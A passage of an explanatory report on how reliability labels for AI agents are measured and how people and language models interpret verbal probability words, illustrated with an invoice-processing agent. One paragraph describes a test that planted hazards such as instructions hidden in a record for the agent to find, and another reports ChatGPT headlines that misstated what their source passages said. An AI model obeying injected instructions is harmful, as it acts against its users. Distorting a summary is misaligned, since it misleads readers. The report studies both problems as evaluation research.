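Even that conclusion depends on the 200 results being independent. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, warns that 2,000 related responses can contain much less information than 2,000 independent ones, which makes the usual intervals too narrow. Suppose the test invoices came from 20 suppliers, ten from each, and the agent's results for the same supplier had a correlation of 0.2. (Kelly and colleagues found correlations of 0.09 to 0.20 between closely related questions for the leading models.) The 200 invoices would then provide only as much information as about 71 independent ones (200 / (1 + 9 × 0.2)). The interval would widen to about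 88–98.4%, and the company could no longer rule out that the agent meets its threshold.

### Twenty in a row

Many jobs succeed only if every part does. Suppose the company pays supplier invoices in runs of 20 and has to cancel a run if any entry is wrong. If mistakes are independent, an agent with a 95% success rate has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of getting all 20 invoices right, and an agent with a 99% success rate has an 82% chance. The firm's scheme rates both agents "highly reliable", even though the first would spoil most payment runs and the second fewer than one in five.

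If mistakes are not independent, these figures can be badly wrong in either direction. Suppose the company has 20 suppliers who send equal numbers of invoices, and the agent always misreads one supplier's layout but makes no other mistakes. Its success rate is 95%. Every payment run fails if each contains one invoice from every supplier, while 95% of runs succeed if each contains 20 invoices from a single supplier. The independence formula predicts that 36% of runs will succeed in both cases.

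Testers therefore need to distinguish success on at least one of k attempts, called pass@k, from success on all k attempts, called pass^k. For one task with success rate p and independent attempts, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k is pᵏ. With a 95.5% success rate and four attempts, an agent has a more than 99.99% chance of succeeding at least once, but only an 83% chance of succeeding every time. A vendor who quotes pass@k is assuming that someone can recognise a good attempt and discard the others, which is reasonable for drafting a letter but not for sending a payment.

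Kelly and colleagues tested 18 current models on 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single attempts. If it had been equally likely to answer every prompt correctly, it would have been right on all four of four attempts for about 91.5% of prompts, and on at least one for practically all of them. The actual figures were 97.5% and 97.9%. Nearly all its failures came from a few prompts that it repeatedly got wrong, so retrying would hardly have helped.

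Small changes to a prompt had a much larger effect. Each prompt belonged to a group of four close variants, and failing one variant only weakly predicted failing the others. GPT-6.2 Astra got all 16 attempts right (four on each variant) in 92.4% of groups. If an invoice agent behaved the same way, resubmitting a misread invoice would be useless, but changing its layout slightly might well work. This is a prediction about agents, because the prompts tested were single questions that required no actions. The researchers also chose prompts that earlier models had failed, so the percentages don't describe everyday work.

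Agents that carry out long series of actions seem to vary more between attempts. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran an agent powered by GPT-5, a 2025 model, ten times on each of a set of ordinary computer tasks. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks, but all ten times on only about 36%. Here too, the failures clustered on particular tasks. In three-run tests, the agent succeeded on 57.6% of attempts and on all three attempts for 45.4% of tasks. If every task had been equally hard, it would have succeeded all three times on only 19% of them.

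Whether a mistake recurs also depends on its cause. In *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark for data-science agents, an agent that made a data-science mistake on one run made it on all three runs 51.9% of the time, compared with 8.3% for tool or software failures. A sensible deployer would let an agent retry after a crash but send a misunderstanding to a person. *DeepEdu-F* (2026) hints that mistakes also carry over to new tasks, even when the system records a lesson after each failure. Of 142 failures, 115 resembled a later failure on a different task. This evidence is weaker because *DeepEdu-F* judged resemblance by comparing written descriptions of the errors, and similar descriptions can have different causes.

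### The conditions a word drops

Every success rate comes from a particular mix of tasks. Suppose that 180 of the firm's 200 test invoices were digital and 20 were scans, and that the agent got 177 of the digital ones (98%) and 14 of the scans (70%) right, for a total of 191. If half of the company's own invoices are scans, it should expect a success rate of about 84%, far below the 91.7–97.6% interval. The interval accounts for chance in drawing the sample, but not for a difference between the test's mix of invoices and the company's. Zhao cites a case in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another, so its estimated reliability depended heavily on the assumed mix of the two.

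An agent's tools and surroundings matter just as much. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) tested 16 models on the same tasks in a tidy setting and in one with four planted hazards. Someone other than the user asked to change the task, a record contained instructions aimed at the agent, a message invited the agent to change something in an unrelated app, and a tool returned an error without showing whether the action had gone through. An invoice agent could meet all four. For example, a supplier's employee might email new bank details, or the payment system might fail halfway through a payment, and an agent that retried without checking could pay twice.

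The average pass rate fell from 69.5% to 31.3% when all four hazards were present. Claude Fable 5.1 dropped from 96.6% to 56.0%, so a label from the tidy test would have been especially misleading for one of the best models. The 31.3% doesn't estimate ordinary performance either, because Lia and Dipta planted the hazards and usually told the agent to read the messages containing them. Zhao distinguishes tests designed to find faults from tests that estimate how often faults will occur in use, and this is the first kind. To estimate ordinary performance, a deployer would need to know how often such hazards turn up in its own inbox.

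Permissions determine what a mistake can do. The agents in that experiment could change records in any app, and only the user's request indicated which apps to leave alone. A company that blocks access to those apps makes one of the four failures impossible. If a firm tested an invoice agent that could only draft payments, and a company then let it send them, the label would stay the same, but an error that would have remained a draft could now become a payment.

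Supervision changes what a good record means. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable on its own. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) summarises a study which found that most agents in commercial use run for only a handful of steps before a person intervenes. If a vendor calls an agent "reliable" because its customers are happy, some of the credit belongs to the people who caught its mistakes, and a deployer who runs the agent without supervision will lose that protection.

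Finally, a label applies only to the model version and settings that were tested. When Kelly and colleagues reduced how much Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned before answering, the share of groups in which it got all 16 attempts right fell from 80.5% to 63.1%. A deployer who chose the lower setting to save money would have a noticeably less dependable product under the same name. Providers can also replace a model without the deployer doing anything. Google has withdrawn Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of the newest models in the Princeton tracker, and now redirects requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash, which the tracker doesn't cover. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) recommends regular retesting, partly because newer models had not always proved more reliable.

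Zhao proposes that a reliability claim should name the users, unit of work, kind of failure, version and period it covers. For the invoice agent, the claim might read: "In November 2026, version 2.1 processed 180 digital and 20 scanned invoices and entered 191 of the 200 correctly. It could draft payments but not send them, and nobody corrected its work. It needs retesting after any change of model or settings."

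## How readers turn a word into a number

A deployer who sees "highly reliable" without a success rate has to estimate the rate. Psychologists have studied how people turn words into numbers since the 1960s, mostly using probability words such as "likely". People assign widely different numbers to the same word, and they tend to interpret strong words as milder than the author intended.

### Measuring what a word means to a reader

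The quickest way to measure how a reader interprets a word is to ask for a best estimate, the single number the reader thinks the author had in mind. Many experiments also ask for the lowest and highest numbers the author could have meant. Two readers can have the same best estimate for "likely", such as 75%, while one would accept anything from 55% to 95% and the other only 70% to 80%.

A membership function gives a fuller picture. The reader scores each of a series of probabilities by how well the word describes it, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The scores are not probabilities and don't have to add up to 1, since a word can fit several numbers equally well. The psychologists Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu measured such functions with two colleagues in 1986. Here are invented functions for two people at the invoice company.

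| Chance of success | Manager's score for "likely" | Auditor's score for "likely" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 70% | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 80% | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 90% | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.2 |

On reading "likely", the manager would estimate 70% and the auditor 90%. But both think "likely" is a fairly good word for 80%, so if an agent succeeds 80% of the time, neither will feel misled. They could use the word with each other for years without noticing that they mean different things. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, call this an "illusion of communication".

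Averaging the probabilities, each weighted by its score, reduces a function to one number. If m(p) is the score for probability p, the average is:

Σ p·m(p) / Σ m(p)

For the manager this gives 70%, the same as the best estimate. For the auditor it gives about 83%, because the scores fall slowly below 90% and the scale stops at 100%. So two methods can give different numbers for the same reader, especially near the ends of the scale, where any useful agent's success rate lies.

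### The climate experiments

Budescu and colleagues tested whether the public understood the IPCC's probability words. They recruited 223 people from the University of Illinois community, 60% of them students, and showed them 13 sentences from the 2007 climate report, some slightly altered. One sentence stated that heat waves and heavy rain would "very likely" become more frequent. For each sentence, participants moved a slider to show the lowest, best and highest values they thought the authors intended.

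The researchers compared four formats. Some participants saw only the sentences, and others could also click a button to see the IPCC's table of bands. The rest saw a range printed beside the word in every sentence, either the IPCC's own band or a narrower range within it.

Having the table a click away helped only a little. The IPCC uses "very likely" for chances above 90%. Only 3% of people without the table gave lowest and highest values that both lay in that band, compared with 6% of people with it. Printing the range in the sentence worked better. It cut the share of best estimates outside the IPCC's bands from 53% to 41% and moved the typical estimate for every word further from 50%.

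| Term | IPCC band | Median best estimate, no range printed | Median best estimate, range printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | More than 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | More than 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Less than 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Less than 10% | 33% | 17% |

Regressive reading means interpreting a word as closer to 50% than its author intended. It was strongest for "very unlikely". Without a printed range, readers' median estimate for "very unlikely" was the same as for "unlikely".

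The median reading of "very likely" was 86%, close to the IPCC's 90%, but a quarter of the participants put the phrase below 70%. Each person's answers were fairly stable from one sentence to the next, so most of the spread came from differences between people. Age, sex and attitudes to climate change did not explain those differences. Many people also broke the intended order of the terms, for example by giving "likely" a higher number than "very likely". Of those who saw no printed ranges, 64% did this at least once, compared with 50% of those who saw them.

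In 2012 Budescu's team repeated the comparison with a national sample of Americans. The readings were again regressive, but this time they varied with people's ideology and views on climate change. The benefit of printed ranges did not depend on either.

The largest test followed in 2014, with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) reports almost 11,000 valid responses. Each participant read eight IPCC sentences. One group had the IPCC's table, and the other saw the probability range beside the word every time. In all 25 samples, people took the words to mean chances closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the vast majority put "very likely" at around 70%.

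The table below shows how many estimates fell inside the IPCC's bands. The last column shows how many would if people picked numbers between 0 and 100 at random.

| Term | With the IPCC's table | With the band beside the word | Random picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 19% | 37% | 10% |
| Likely | 38% | 48% | 34% |
| Unlikely | 37% | 43% | 33% |
| Very unlikely | 16% | 32% | 10% |

Printing the band beside the word raised the average share of consistent estimates across the four terms from 27% to 40%, and roughly doubled the share for the two extreme terms. It also brought the readings in different languages closer together.

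Readers with the table did barely better than random picks for "likely" and "unlikely", but they weren't guessing. Their errors leaned towards 50% in every country, whereas random errors would have fallen on both sides of the intended meaning.

The 60% of estimates that fell outside a range printed in the same sentence are harder to explain. Respondents were asked what the authors meant, but some may have given their own opinion of the forecast, and negative wording confuses others. A deployer with money at stake has more reason than a survey respondent to read the range carefully, so printed ranges might work better on AI labels than they did in the survey.

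Translation is another source of error. In 2013, 110 psychology students in London and 84 in Jinan, China, gave numbers for the IPCC's seven terms, without a surrounding sentence or a table. The Chinese students' medians were 86.5% for "virtually certain", 70% for "very likely" and 50% for "likely", which put "likely" level with "about as likely as not". On average, the Chinese students' numbers were 20 points away from 50%, compared with 32 for the British students. Only 37% of the British students and 6% of the Chinese students put all the terms in the intended order.

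The IPCC's own Chinese translation used a word for "unlikely" that literally means "impossible", and about half of the Chinese students took it to mean 0%. English speakers had trouble too. When the researchers repeated the experiment in public parks, one woman in London gave "exceptionally unlikely" a high number because "exceptionally" sounded positive. A testing firm that sells its ratings in several countries would have to check how readers interpret every translation of "highly reliable", and perhaps the original wording too.

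### The part played by overlapping bands

Budescu thinks the IPCC's choice of bands is part of the problem and recommends removing the overlaps. People don't usually say "likely" when they could say "very likely", so if a tester calls an agent "likely" to succeed, a listener will assume that the chance isn't 95%.

A reader who reasons like this will narrow the IPCC's band for "likely" from 66–100% to 66–90%, even while looking at the table. That lowers the midpoint from 83% to 78%, so the overlap could move a careful reader's estimate about five points towards 50%.

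The overlap between the bands can't be the main cause of regressive reading. The students in London and Jinan and the Illinois participants who had only the sentences read the terms regressively without ever seeing the bands. The overlap also hardly affects "very likely", which shares only the range from 99% to 100% with a stronger term. And it makes some readers look better than they should, because anyone who takes "likely" to mean 95% counts as consistent.

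A more important cause seems to be that the bands don't match ordinary speech. Budescu and other researchers based new bands on the numbers Americans gave for the same four terms in everyday use, then tested them on British and Australian readers' answers. About 40% of the answers fell inside the new bands, compared with 26% of the same answers for the IPCC's bands. Regressive reading is a gap between what the writer means and what the reader understands, and the writer can close part of it by choosing different bands.

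### Fifty years of estimates

*The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities* (Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2022) combines 21 studies from 1967 to 2018 in which people gave percentages for probability words. It gives a pooled mean for each of 35 expressions that appeared in at least four studies. The means range from 7% for "impossible" to 95% for "definite" and are spread fairly evenly in between. The mean is 50% for "perhaps" and 62% for "reasonably possible".

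Near the ends of a scale, a few outlying answers can pull the mean away from what most people chose, which is how "impossible" can average 7%. If nine people in ten take "definite" to mean 100% and the tenth takes it to mean 50%, the mean is 95%, a number nobody chose. A pooled mean is therefore a poor guide to how any one deployer will read a word.

The same effect could make readings look regressive, since errors near 100% can only go down. But it doesn't explain the climate results. Budescu and colleagues reported medians, which a few stray answers hardly move, and those were regressive too.

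The studies that Vogel and colleagues combined also disagreed with one another, and for 29 of the 35 expressions the differences were larger than chance would easily produce. About half of the studies presented the words in a neutral context and a third in a medical one, and more than half used students. Vogel and colleagues also cite earlier work in which readings of "likely" ranged from 50% to 95%. An average over such different groups gives the middle of a wide range and can't show how a purchasing manager would interpret the words in a test report.

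Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, drew on these estimates to create a scale for training models to express doubt about their answers. They set "likely" at 55–70%, "very likely" at 80–90% and "certain" above 90%. These ranges are reasonable for trivia questions, which the models often got wrong, but on the same scale an invoice agent would be "certain" to succeed whether it made 20 mistakes a month or nearly 200.

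### When the reader is a language model

A deployer with dozens of agents to compare may ask a language model to summarise the test reports or draw up a shortlist. The model then interprets the labels before any person sees them.

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) asked 19 models what probability each of 11 expressions stands for, repeating each question ten times per model. It compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The newest model tested was GPT-5.5, so the results may not hold for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

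The models ranked the words in the same order as people do and gave almost the same numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave higher numbers than people for most of the other words. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% among the models and 37% among people.

Giving higher numbers to both "likely" and "unlikely" differs from regressive reading, because it moves "unlikely" closer to 50% but "likely" further away. Compared with a person, a model would tend to rate an agent slightly better if it is described as "likely to succeed" and slightly worse if it is described as "unlikely to fail".

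People interpret "likely to succeed" and "unlikely to fail" differently. In the older studies, their average numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to only 85%. If people use the same numbers for agents, they will expect an agent that is "unlikely to fail" to succeed 15 percentage points more often than one that is "likely to succeed". The models' numbers add up to about 96%, so for them the difference would be only about four points. A tester who switched from one phrase to the other could change how reliable human readers think an agent is while hardly affecting a model's summary.

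Petridis and colleagues also tested whether the models were consistent with themselves. They gave a model a random number from 0 to 100 and asked for a word to describe it, then separately asked the same model what number that word meant. On average, GPT-5.5's answer was 4.5 points from the original number, Claude Opus 4.5's was 6.6 points away, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5's was 15 points away. A model that always answered 50 would be off by 25 points on average. GPT-5.4 nano and three small open models did worse, and the results for one of the three, Mistral-7B, were indistinguishable from chance.

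Some of this error is unavoidable. If a model uses only k evenly spaced numbers, each covers a stretch of the scale 100/k points wide. A random point in that stretch is, on average, a quarter of the width from the middle, or 25/k points. GPT-5.5 used 15 numbers, so about 1.7 of its 4.5 points of error came from having too few numbers and the rest from inconsistency. Similarly, five labels spread evenly over the whole scale would leave readers off by five points on average, even if everyone agreed on what the labels meant.

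An average error of 4.5 points is impressive on a scale of 0 to 100, but it is the difference between an agent that gets 95% of invoices right and one that gets 99.5% right. The models may do better near the top of the scale, but the published averages cover the whole scale.

Asking the models to explain their answers usually made each model's numbers more consistent, but it made the models disagree more with each other. It also introduced some strange mistakes, as when GPT-5.4 nano once reversed the scale in its explanation and put "impossible" at 90%. A deployer who uses a small, cheap model to read labels should check its reasoning as well as its conclusion.

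Older models' readings also differed from people's for some words but not others. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, compared GPT-4's readings of 17 expressions with those of 123 people. The readings clearly differed for 12 of the expressions. GPT-4's median was 15 points away from people's for "likely" but matched theirs for "highly likely" and "almost certain". Asking GPT-4 in Chinese changed its median for "highly likely" by ten points.

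#### How a model's own knowledge changes its reading

A model's reading of a word can also depend on whether the statement the word describes is true. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) tested 94 people and ten language models on sentences such as one in which Sonia believes it is "unlikely" to rain today. Both groups had to judge how likely Sonia thought rain was, not how likely they thought it was themselves.

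Most of the models did well with statements that nobody could check, such as a claim that someone's boss has two pets. Two people reading the same phrase chose the same number, to the nearest five, only about 18% of the time. The best model, an early version of Gemini, matched a randomly chosen person about 25% of the time, close to the highest possible rate of 28%. Models tend to give the most common human answer, while people's answers vary around it.

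The models did worse on general-knowledge statements. For the same phrase, the six best models gave numbers that were seven points lower on average when the statement was false than when it was true. The gap for people was much smaller. In a second test with 400 other statements, the gap was between 6 and 17 points for nine of the ten models. The models were supposed to report the speaker's confidence, but their answers partly reflected the models' own knowledge.

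This can affect even a summary that contains no numbers. Belem and colleagues asked ChatGPT for headlines for two short passages with the same structure, each reporting that scientists thought something was "probable". The headlines had scientists "conclude" that human activity causes climate change, but had a study "suggest" a "possible link" between vaccines and autism. The second headline doesn't report what its passage stated, though many readers will be glad of it.

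A model that summarises reliability labels might therefore read "reliable" more generously for an agent from a company praised in its training data than for one from a company that doesn't appear there. The praise might also be about a version the company has since replaced. This is a guess based on models from 2024. Petridis and colleagues tested newer models on single words with no statement attached, so their results don't show whether newer models still have this problem.

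#### When a model chooses the word

An agent can also use such words to rate its own work, for example by marking an entry as "very likely correct". Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected answers in which models had expressed their confidence in words, and gave each expression the number that best predicted whether the answers containing it were right.

When GPT-4o answered a set of science questions, "very likely" corresponded to a 36% chance of being correct, although people take it to mean about 85%. "Almost certain" corresponded to 68%, compared with 92% for people. "Sure" corresponded to 84%, almost exactly what people would expect.

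These numbers show how often GPT-4o was right when it used a phrase such as "very likely", not how it would interpret that phrase in somebody else's report. Some of them are probably unstable. Plain "likely" came out at 0%, which may only mean that GPT-4o seldom used it and was wrong when it did. GPT-4o is also an old model, but anyone who lets an agent flag its own doubtful invoices should count how often the agent is right when it uses each phrase before relying on that phrase.

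### Predictions for "reliable" and "highly reliable"

In the Illinois experiment, a quarter of readers put "very likely" at least 16 points below the median. Managers who see an agent labeled "highly reliable" could easily differ by as much.

The testing firm in the earlier example uses "highly reliable" for success rates of 95–99%. Deployers will probably read that label regressively, as a lower rate than the firm means, partly because there is little room to overestimate. If an agent's success rate is 98.5%, a deployer's estimate can be at most 1.5 points too high, but it could easily be ten points too low.

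A regressive reading makes a deployer undervalue a good agent, and the loss grows with the agent's reliability. If the manager takes "highly reliable" to mean 90% when the true rate is 99%, the company will keep paying a clerk $4,000 a month to prevent $2,000 worth of mistakes, wasting $2,000. If the true rate is 99.9%, the clerk will prevent only $200 worth of mistakes, and the company will waste $3,800.

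Sometimes the misreading does no harm. If the agent's true rate is 95.5% and the manager reads the label as 85%, the company keeps the clerk, which is the right decision anyway.

How deployers would read "reliable" is harder to predict. The firm uses it for 90–95%, but many people would expect more than 95% from anything described that way. They would overestimate the agent, as the finance manager did in the first example. Deployers might even assign too high a number to "reliable" and too low a number to "highly reliable," so that the two labels would mean nearly the same thing to them, as "unlikely" and "very unlikely" did to the people in Illinois.

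Some deployers may also read a label as a number for something it doesn't measure. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes the alarm in 2015 when the World Health Organization's cancer agency put processed meat in its top group of carcinogens. The group indicates whether something can cause cancer, but many people thought it showed how much processed meat raises the risk. A deployer could similarly mistake a label based on consistency for a success rate, although the Princeton researchers measure consistency separately from accuracy.

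Even with the right words, the existing experiments would have measured answers too coarsely to settle these questions. The slider in Illinois was 11.5 centimetres long, so 98% and 99% were about a millimetre apart. Participants in the study by Belem and colleagues could answer only in steps of five percentage points, so they could not choose anything between 95% and 100%. For the invoice company, the difference between 98% and 99% is 20 mistakes a month. In an experiment with deployers, it would be better to ask how many mistakes they expect in 1,000 invoices.

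If deployers use language models to interpret the labels, the errors will probably differ. Models tend to assign slightly higher numbers to positive words than people do, so they may undervalue good agents less. Their numbers also vary less. A hundred managers reading a label themselves would misread it in different ways, so some of their errors would cancel out across the market, but if they all used the same model, they would probably make much the same mistake about the same agent.

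## How severity, phrasing and prior belief change the reading

Even one manager may read the same word in different ways. Suppose a tester reports that the invoice agent is "unlikely" to enter a wrong date and "unlikely" to pay the wrong supplier. The tester may mean the same error rate both times, but the manager may not assume so. Readers' estimates depend partly on how bad an outcome would be, how common they think it is, what they already believed and how the writer phrased the chance.

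### How bad and how common

Paying the wrong supplier is worse than entering a wrong date, but people probably also expect it to happen less often. Serious harms are usually rarer than minor ones, so if people read the same word differently for each, it is hard to tell whether severity or expected frequency is the reason. The title of a 1996 paper by Fischer and Jungermann asks whether "rarely" means the same for headaches as for blindness, which differ in both respects.

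Weber and Hilton (1990), in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words*, tried to separate the effect of severity from that of the base rate, which is how often something happens in general. Patt and Schrag (2003), in *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*, describe one of the experiments. People imagined their doctor using a phrase such as "slight chance" about warts, stomach ulcers or skin cancer, and estimated the probability the doctor had in mind. At first they gave lower numbers for the more serious conditions, which Weber and Hilton attributed to base rates. When told that the conditions were equally common, they gave higher numbers as severity increased, up to a point, but lower numbers again for life-threatening illnesses. Weber and Hilton also found strong effects of context that neither severity nor base rates explained.

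The effect of base rates is easier to predict. In *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions* (1986), Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox asked professional weather forecasters to interpret these expressions in medical situations, and students to interpret them in matched forecasts of common and uncommon events. People gave higher numbers to "possible", and to stronger words such as "usually", when they thought the event was common.

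For an AI label, the base rate is whatever the deployer thinks agents normally achieve. A manager whose last agent got seven invoices in ten right will probably take "usually succeeds" to mean a lower rate than one whose last agent hardly ever failed. This prediction has fairly good support, since "usually" is one of the words the experiments covered. A label can therefore mislead people whose experience of agents is a year or two out of date.

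Base rates can affect how people interpret even a numerical probability. Windschitl and Weber, in *The interpretation of "likely" depends on context, but "70%" is 70% — right?*, told participants that a traveller had a 30% chance of catching a mild form of malaria. Some thought the traveller was going to Calcutta and others Honolulu. The Calcutta group tended to describe the same 30% in terms that implied a higher chance, such as "somewhat unlikely" rather than "quite unlikely", and later remembered a higher figure.

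To isolate the effect of severity, researchers have to change an event's consequences without changing the event. *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications* (Liefgreen, Jenkins and colleagues, 2024) summarises a 2011 experiment in which Harris and Corner did this. Participants read that a rise in sea level was "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely". Some read that it would make an island disappear, others that high cliffs protected the island. The first group gave the rise a higher probability.

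A similar experiment could ask managers how often the invoice agent will misread a bank account number. Half would learn that the bank rejects any payment whose name and number don't match, and the other half that the money would go to a stranger.

Patt and Schrag got the opposite result with science students at Boston University. Some of the students played television viewers who had heard a forecaster call an event "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely". Their most common estimate of its probability was 1–10% for a devastating hurricane and 10–33% for a few early snow flurries. Base rates could explain the difference, because the students may have thought hurricanes in Boston were rarer than September snow.

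Another explanation, from Patt and Schrag, is that viewers expect forecasters to exaggerate dangers and correct for it. The rest of their 152 students played forecasters and had to put a 10% chance into words, and they did choose stronger words for the hurricane. If writers exaggerate and readers discount to match, readers still infer the right probability. But a scheme with fixed bands requires writers to stop exaggerating, and readers who go on discounting will then underestimate the chance of the worst outcomes.

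Professional forecasters don't seem to discount in this way. Liefgreen and colleagues ran two studies with 363 weather professionals in Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and Vietnam. The forecasters saw a numerical chance of some impact, such as flood damage, and marked a warning on a grid of severity and likelihood. Many chose a higher likelihood category for a severe impact than for a minor one with the same numerical chance, even though the grid had a separate scale for severity. When the forecasters in the larger study turned warnings back into percentages, they gave higher numbers for severe impacts. The two biases could therefore add up instead of cancelling out.

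In the first study, the likelihood categories rose with severity in the Philippines but not in Indonesia, while in the second they rose in Indonesia but not in the Philippines. Base rates may also have affected the results. Severe impacts are normally rare, and a 40% chance of something that normally happens 20% of the time can reasonably count as "likely".

Raising an estimate because the outcome is severe can be sensible. Suppose the manager thinks the agent's rate of wrong payments is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.4%. If guessing too low is as bad as guessing too high by the same amount, the best guess is 0.2%. If guessing too low is three times as bad, the best guess is 0.3%, which has a three-in-four chance of being too high.

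A manager who uses the raised figure to calculate costs counts the severity twice, once in the error rate and again in the loss per error. With 2,000 invoices a month and a loss of $900 per wrong payment, a rate of 0.2% costs $3,600 a month, less than the $4,000 the company pays for checking. A rate of 0.3% costs $5,400, so a manager who starts from that rate will keep a clerk the company doesn't need.

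For "unlikely to pay the wrong supplier", severity will tend to raise the manager's estimate and the low base rate to lower it. The experiments give good reason to expect that deployers will read "unlikely" differently for different failures, but they don't show which reading will be higher. If a report doesn't indicate how common each failure is, the base rate may well have the larger effect, as it did in Weber and Hilton's first set of answers, and deployers would then underestimate the rate of serious failures.

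### Phrases that point to success or failure

Two phrases can also convey the same probability but different advice. A phrase's directionality is whether it tends to draw attention to an event happening or to it not happening, apart from the probability it conveys. In *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, Teigen (2022) describes how to test for directionality by asking people for reasons. When a tennis player is said to have "a chance" of winning, people explain that she is strong and skilful, but when it is "uncertain" that she will win, they mention her opponent's skills.

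Teigen and his colleague Wibecke Brun showed that this can change decisions. Participants read about a woman considering a new and controversial migraine treatment. When they were told there was "some possibility" that it would help, nearly everyone advised her to try it. When they were told it was "quite uncertain" that it would help, only a third did, although people take both phrases to mean a chance of about 30–35%. Of those who saw only a numerical probability, 58% recommended the treatment.

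Directional phrases can also suggest how the speaker's estimate has changed. People typically call an event "probable" after raising their estimate from 30% to 60%, but "not certain" after lowering it from 90% to 60%. Anthropic's description of Claude Opus 4.6 as "not fully reliable" at harder tasks could therefore suggest to some readers that the model did worse than expected, even if it didn't.

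If an invoice agent gets 95% of invoices right, a tester could truthfully write that it "usually succeeds" or that it "occasionally fails". A manager who reads "usually succeeds" is more likely to think of reasons for success, such as the standard layout of most invoices, and to let the agent work alone. If the report says "occasionally fails", the manager is more likely to think of crooked scans and angry suppliers, and to consider a clerk worth the money.

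"Usually" is a natural word for something that happens 75% of the time, but few people would say that an agent "occasionally fails" if it failed on one in four invoices. So the manager might take "occasionally fails" to mean a higher success rate than "usually" and still be more inclined to keep the clerk. An experiment that asked managers only for a percentage would miss the effect on that decision.

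"Occasionally fails" happens to be the right advice for the invoice company, because the agent's 95% success rate is below the company's threshold of 98%. "Usually succeeds" would be better advice for a company with a threshold of 85%. A tester who doesn't know the threshold can't tell which advice to give, so it is fairer to use both phrases, much as Teigen suggests alternating between the two frames.

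Directionality also affects how people combine opinions. When two financial analysts both call a rise in share prices "rather likely", people conclude that it is "quite likely". When both call it "not completely certain", people conclude that the chance is lower than either analyst meant. A deployer who reads two reviews of an agent may also draw a more extreme conclusion than either reviewer meant, even if the second review adds no evidence because both reviewers used the same test results.

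#### Why "unlikely" sounds poorly supported

Official scales mostly use negative terms for low probabilities. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) compared "unlikely" with positive phrases such as "a small possibility" in eight experiments with 4,150 people. In one experiment, 481 UK residents saw one phrase or the other in several short tasks about climate forecasts.

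| | "It is unlikely" | "There is a small possibility" |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability readers assigned | 24% | 19% |
| Chose a reason why the event would not happen | 97% | 20% |
| Thought the speaker disagreed with other scientists | 48% | 22% |
| Picked a sea-level rise that no climate model had produced | 60% | 11% |

Readers gave "unlikely" the slightly higher number, but most used it for things that don't happen. This was clearest in the sea-level task, where participants looked at a graph of how many climate models predicted each rise, then completed a sentence about which rise was "unlikely". Most chose a rise that no model had predicted, including people who had answered every question about the graph correctly. Research on exam grades found something similar, according to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*.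 People called a grade "improbable" if nobody had got it, rather than if only a few had.

In another experiment by Juanchich and colleagues, 802 people read an IPCC forecast about whether global warming would reach 3 °C and estimated how many climate scientists out of 100 would agree with it. The average was 42 when the IPCC called such warming "unlikely", 59 when it gave "a small probability" and 62 when it gave "a 10–33% probability". Replacing "unlikely" with a statement that it was "likely" that warming would not reach 3 °C didn't raise the average, which was 40.

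People also thought that "unlikely" forecasts rested on weaker evidence, but this varied with the subject. When the forecasts appeared as newspaper headlines, the difference was clear for rising temperatures in Australia but not for falling rainfall in Africa.

It is less certain whether the wording changes what people do or how concerned they are. Players of a computer game were less likely to evacuate when told a landslide was "unlikely" than when told it had "a small probability". But the four forecasts about 3 °C of warming caused about the same concern. In a later experiment with 873 people, "unlikely" did reduce concern.

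If deployers react as these readers did, "unlikely to pay the wrong supplier" will suggest to them that nobody saw the agent do so in testing. That would be a serious misreading if the agent had paid the wrong supplier in 3% of its tests. Saying instead that "there is a small probability that it will pay the wrong supplier" should make the manager more likely to prepare for the mistake. The evidence that wording shifts readers' attention in this way is strong, because the effect appeared repeatedly and was large.

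The finding about consensus probably matters less for AI labels. People have heard for years that climate scientists disagree, while a reliability label usually comes from one testing firm. Deployers who read "unlikely" might still conclude that the firm had done little testing, but the evidence for that is weaker.

### What readers already believe

Prior beliefs may affect what number a reader gives a word. Readings of the IPCC's terms varied with climate views in Budescu's 2012 national survey, but not in the Illinois university sample, possibly because a university community probably holds a narrower range of opinions than a whole country. Wintle and colleagues found no clear link between political orientation and best estimates for statements from intelligence reports. This is consistent with the 2012 result, because being conservative or liberal gives a reader little reason to expect,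 for example, that Afghanistan will deteriorate.

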